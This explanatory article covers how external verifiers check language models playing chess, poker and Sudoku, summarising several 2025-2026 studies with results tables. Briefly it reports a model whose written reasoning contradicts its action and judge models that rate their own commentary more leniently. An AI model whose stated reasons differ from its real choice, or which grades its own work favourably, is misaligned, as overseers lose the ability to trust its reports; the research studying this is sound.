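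Programming mistakes are also harder to catch when a solver reports "no solution." If a programmer translating River Crossing for a solver forgets the rule about who may be together, the solver may return an illegal plan, but replaying it under the original rules will expose the mistake. If the programmer instead adds a restriction that the puzzle does not have, the solver may report that a solvable puzzle is impossible. There is then no plan to replay, and even a perfectly checked proof would be about the wrong puzzle. Someone has to inspect the translation, or at least test it on similar puzzles with known solutions.

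A solver may also run out of time or memory before it determines whether a puzzle can be solved. It should then report "unknown". A researcher who labels the puzzle "unsolvable" instead is treating an unfinished search as a proof, and any model that later solves the puzzle would be marked wrong.

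## Connecting a verifier to a model

A verifier can catch a fault only in what it receives. If it receives just the model's final move, it may approve a normal-looking move on a board that could never occur. Developers can use a verifier to check the user's input before it reaches the model, give the model a list of legal moves, reject an illegal answer and request another, or check the factual claims in the model's explanation.

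### One faulty query through four checks

Suppose a user sends this position and asks for White's best move and the reason for it:

`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4K3/4K2R w K - 0 40`

This is the example string from the first section, with the pawn on e2 mistyped as a second white king.

Checking the input with python-chess's validity function catches the mistake immediately, and the program can then tell the user that White has kings on e1 and e2. It can also pass this message to the model, which might suggest a pawn on e2 as the likely correction. The check has to run on the user's own text, because a model that first converts a photograph or description into FEN may leave out the second king, and the program will then approve a position the user never sent.

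Supplying a list of moves can hide the fault. A simple move generator goes through White's pieces one by one, so it lists moves for the rook and for both of White's kings. A careful model might notice that the list includes king moves from two different squares. But each move looks ordinary by itself, and a model that picks `h1h8`, a rook check, has followed its instructions.

If the developer rejects illegal answers instead, `h1h8` still passes because the rook has a clear path up the board, but two better answers fail. A model that treats the king on e2 as a pawn without saying so may suggest `e2e4`, which is legal in the position the user intended, but the checker rejects it because a king cannot move two squares. If the model answers that White has two kings, a checker that accepts only moves will find none and prompt the model again.

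The chess tournament on Kaggle's Game Arena, a site where language models compete at games, uses a strict version of this arrangement. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a model gets no list of moves and at most three retries, and it forfeits the game if all four attempts fail. This rule is harmless in a game that starts from a legal position, but in a chess assistant it would count a correct report of an impossible board as a failed answer.

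Checking the explanation may not help either. Suppose the model writes that the rook gives check on h8 and that no black piece attacks the white king on e1. Both claims are true, but the model never mentions the second white king on e2. The program would find the fault only if the model made a claim that depended on the number of kings, such as "White has just a king and a rook".

Only the input check reliably catches the second king. The other three are better suited to errors the model makes on a valid board, and nearly all the published evidence is about those errors.

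### Supplying moves and facts

In *ChessArena* (2025), a set of chess tests for language models, supplying the legal moves almost eliminated illegal ones and improved the models' overall results. But models without a reasoning stage, including DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen3, often picked a move from the list without analyzing the position. Without the list, they considered each piece's options on the same board and often found a better move. Some models that Kolasani and colleagues tested still made illegal moves after requesting a list of legal ones.

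A program can supply both moves and facts about the state. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a program that sits between a poker game and a language model. Before each decision, the program uses fixed rules to classify the model's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far. It then gives the model advice that expert players wrote for that situation, along with a short list of reasonable actions. A validator checks the model's reply. If the reply fails, the program plays the most cautious action on the list, which happened in fewer than 0.1% of hands.

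The table shows results against GTO Wizard, a strong poker program, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
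| PokerSkill's rules with no language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

The gains for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are probably real. Claude Opus 4.7's gain of 83 has a standard error of about 70, so it could be due to chance. The validator probably didn't produce most of the improvement, because the list leaves out actions that are legal but unwise, and the rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues did not test the validator separately, so we don't know how many chips it saved. The low fallback rate shows only that the models nearly always gave a usable reply.

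The supplied facts address errors that a validator cannot catch. In one hand played with an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 held 4♥ 7♠ with 5♥ 4♣ 3♥ 4♠ 3♠ on the table, a full house of fours and threes. It wrote that it held a king and a queen and had not made a pair. The rules allow the same actions with either hand, so a legality check would not have caught the mistake.

Such a program needs its own check for duplicate cards. If it classified hands by rank alone, it would label A♠ K♠ on a flop of A♠ 7♦ 2♣ as a pair of aces. The model would then be even less likely to flag the repeated ace, because its input would already include a classification of the hand.

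### Rejecting an answer and asking again

Writing a separate checker for every game takes a lot of work, so *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could write its own. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had lost many games in the Kaggle chess tournament, 78% of them because of illegal moves.

For each of 145 text-based games, Gemini wrote two functions in Python. One proposes a legal move, and the other decides whether a given move is legal. The system improved them as follows:

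1. The code plays in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping if it crashes or makes an illegal move.
2. The system selects up to five failed steps and collects their error messages.
3. Gemini rewrites the code to fix the errors.
4. The system keeps several versions and chooses one to improve next. It favours versions with a high share of legal moves but sometimes tries others.

Training took 14.5 rounds on average, but 64 for standard chess. In new tests, the finished code had a legal-move rate of 100% in all 145 games. The results were slightly worse when Gemini chose the moves and the code only checked them, with some illegal moves getting through in 7 of the 16 one-player games that Lou and colleagues examined this way. The next table gives the share of legal moves in six of those 16 games.

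| Game | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini with its own checker | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 60.2% | 77.8% |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 15-puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% | 81.1% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 91.9% | 98.5% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Lights Out | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% rate in the test games may have been easier to achieve because the code seems to have been checking moves it had proposed itself. Gemini could make mistakes that the code never would, and the checker may have accepted some of them. Or the system may have given up after a certain number of retries and submitted an illegal move.

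The test also recorded only the share of moves that were legal, so a checker that wrongly refused half of all legal moves could still score 100%. In chess, a checker that refused every *en passant* capture would never allow an illegal one, but it would sometimes block the model's best move. A fuller test would give the checker every legal move in each position, along with a sample of illegal ones, and report how often it refused legal moves and how often it accepted illegal ones.

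Even so, the checker seems to have helped Gemini play better. Its average score in the one-player games rose from 0.673 to 0.745 out of 1, compared with 0.707 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two-player games, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.3% of the time and lost 38.2%. Lou and colleagues also had Gemini write code that chose moves without help from a language model. This code made no illegal moves in the 16 one-player games and averaged 0.870, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 with high reasoning at 0.844.

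A rejection can also include information about what went wrong. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026) tested how much such feedback helps models that read puzzles from images. They used a MaxSAT solver, a variant of a SAT solver that treats some conditions as compulsory and satisfies as many of the others as it can. The rules of Sudoku were compulsory and the model's digits were optional. When the digits conflicted, the solver found the largest set that fit the rules, and the system highlighted the rest for the model to change.

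The researchers compared this with feedback in words about whether the model's answer was valid. The table gives the number of puzzles solved out of 200.

| Model | One digit at a time, validity only | One digit at a time, MaxSAT | Whole grid, validity only | Whole grid, MaxSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 44 | 45 | 73 |
| Molmo2 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 6 | 10 | 13 |

GPT-5.5's improvement is too large to be explained by chance, but Qwen3-VL's is too small to rule chance out. The MaxSAT feedback included both text and highlighted cells, so it is unclear which helped more.

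This feedback may have worked much like an answer key. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so if the solver also treats the printed digits as compulsory, the largest set it can keep consists of exactly the digits that match the solution. The feedback then marks every wrong digit, including those that break no rule yet. GPT-5.5 still failed to finish 127 of the 200 puzzles, though a 30-minute limit per puzzle may have stopped some attempts early. The solver alone could complete any of the puzzles in a few seconds.

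This system could easily detect an unsolvable Sudoku before the model proposed anything, because the solver would find that the printed digits conflict with the rules. Orvalho and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, so they didn't test this.

### Why not let the model check itself?

Asking the model to review its own answer is simpler than building a verifier, but the review may repeat the original error. For example, GPT-5 mistook the pawn on c4 for a rook in a ChessQA problem and recommended an impossible capture. If it misread the pawn again during review, it would approve the capture. A program that looks up the piece on c4 will not make this mistake.

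In 2024, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues made a general case for outside checkers. In their proposed system, LLM-Modulo, a language model suggests a plan, exact programs check it for faults, and the model tries again until they find none. In related experiments on puzzles and planning, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers and better when an exact checker reviewed them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

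*Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) compared this kind of loop on chess puzzles with pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's ten attempts is right. General-purpose models did better with the loop, while models trained specifically on chess did better with ten attempts. The general-purpose models may have been better at using a message about what went wrong.

Reasoning models need a legality checker less often, because they can reread a position and correct themselves before answering. In the 16 games that Lou and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 made only legal moves in 8 without reasoning and in 14 with high reasoning. But even with high reasoning, more than a fifth of its moves in Peg Jump were illegal, and each game was run only five times at that setting, so rare errors may not have shown up. A checker takes almost no compute, so it is worth keeping even for a model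 that seldom makes illegal moves.

More reasoning doesn't always fix a misread board. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain chess moves. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B failed to produce an explanation for 46 of 50 positions, and the larger Qwen3-32B failed on 31. In one case, Qwen3-32B left out the final `1` when reading the rank `r2q1rk1` and counted seven squares instead of eight. It detected a problem but kept working through the same rank until it reached the length limit, whereas a program could have counted the squares immediately. The limit was only 2,048 tokens, so some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with a higher one.

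### When the checker has the wrong rules

A checker written by a model can contain the model's misunderstandings. In *LLM+AL*, a language model translated 30 puzzles into a formal language, and an exact reasoning program then searched for solutions. At first, only 7 of the translations ran without a syntax error. After the model revised them using the reasoning program's output, 26 ran, but only 15 gave correct answers. The other 11 encoded rules or questions that did not match the original puzzle closely enough to solve it.

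These experiments date from 2024, and newer models should make fewer mistakes, but the method still has a weakness because the model writes its own test questions and decides the right answers. If it wrongly believed that the boat in a river-crossing puzzle could travel empty, it might allow empty trips in the rules and also treat them as correct in the test, so the test would pass despite the error.

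Silent correction could get into a checker in the same way. The Gemini models that filled in the missing rules of *farmers* might also write those rules into the checker's code.

AutoHarness shows how an incomplete checker could accept an impossible board. One of its printed chess functions searches for a side's king from the eighth rank down to the first and stops at the first king it finds. In the query with kings on e1 and e2, it would find the king on e2 and miss the one on e1. Unless another part of the code counts kings, the checker would still approve moves. Nothing in training required Gemini to add such a count, because the boards all came from games that started legally.

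### Checking the explanation

A model can choose a legal move for a false reason, and checking only the move won't reveal that. Checking the reason is harder because a program can't apply the rules of chess to ordinary sentences until a person or another model turns them into specific claims.

Hebbar and colleagues built ACT-Eval to check chess commentary. A language model splits the commentary into claims, and each claim into parts that a program can check. For each part, a judge model, GPT-5.4, chooses from tools that can find pieces, list attacked squares, play out moves or run Stockfish, and then decides whether the part is true.

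For example, according to one commentary, moving a queen to e4 put it in the centre, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an advance up the e-file. The tools confirmed that the queen was on e4, but showed that it did not attack b4 and that a pawn on e5 blocked the file. ACT-Eval marks a whole claim as incorrect if any part of it is false.

The researchers tested models on 325 pairs of a position and a move, taken from a chess book, a recent tournament and online games. The table gives the share of checkable parts of the commentary that the judge found false, both when the model writing it had chess tools and when it did not.

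| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% |

False explanations are therefore common even when the move and the position are legal. But the researchers supplied the moves, so these rates do not measure how often a model picks its own move for a false reason. The improvement from tools was also smaller for whole claims. GPT-5.4's share of fully correct claims rose from 53.9% to 59.4%, and Gemini's stayed at about 74%.

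To test the judge, Hebbar and colleagues asked four experienced chess players to assess 50 claims. The judge agreed with each player on 69% to 83% of the claims, while pairs of players agreed with each other on 73% to 91%. The judge was much more reliable when it called a claim incorrect, with players agreeing 83% to 94% of the time, than when it called a claim correct, with players agreeing only 14% to 57% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring, which counted a player's "mostly correct" as incorrect, but the judge's approval is still weak evidence that a claim is true.

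All four players were highly confident that 29 of the claims were wrong. The judge missed 21% of these with tools and 48% without them. The exact rates are uncertain with only 29 claims, but the result suggests that even a strong model benefits from using a program to inspect the board.

Some errors remained because the judge drew the wrong conclusion from the tools' results. One commentary said that after a knight move, White could not prevent the knight from going to b4 next. The judge tried several replies for White, and the knight could still reach b4 after each one. These results supported the claim, but the judge marked the claim as false. When Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as judge, it tested a pawn move that would stop the knight, found that the move seriously weakened White's position, and accepted the claim.

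The choice of judge also affects the scores. On the positions that both judges assessed, GPT-5.4 found errors in 9.5% of the checkable parts of its own commentary, while Gemini found errors in 12.8%. For Gemini's commentary, GPT-5.4 put the rate at 7.5% and Gemini put it at 3.2%. Each judge found fewer errors in its own commentary than the other judge did, although both gave Gemini's commentary the lower error rate. Neither judge seems neutral enough to settle small differences between models.

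Models also make errors when they explain their poker decisions. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini score models' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: sound strategic principles, correct facts, and consistency between the reasoning and the action. In two-player Limit Texas Hold'em, o4-mini scored 1.65 for facts and 1.88 for consistency, while the small model Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.30 and 1.60. Each score is based on about 20 pieces of reasoning.

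These scores come from the judge model's reading of the text. Dai and colleagues did use an exact calculation in one example, where GPT-4o dismissed K♠ 10♣ as weak and favored folding. An equity calculator put the hand's average share of the pot at about 60%. A program could check many such statements automatically, but it would need the model's assumptions about the opponent's cards as input.

In one poker hand, Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that 3♣ 10♥ was a poor hand and that it should fold, but then it raised. The raise was legal and the assessment of the hand was right, so separate checks on the action and the facts would both pass. To find this error, a checker has to compare the action with the reasoning. The mismatch also suggests that a model's written explanation may not be the reason for its choice, so proving every statement in the explanation true would not establish why the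 model made the move.

Developers could use the same method to check a model's objections. A program could refute every false report of an extra king on Hu and colleagues' rotated boards by counting the kings. A chess assistant could show users an objection when a program confirms it and discard it when the program proves it false. When the program can do neither, as with some claims that a position is unreachable, the assistant should tell the user that the objection is unconfirmed.
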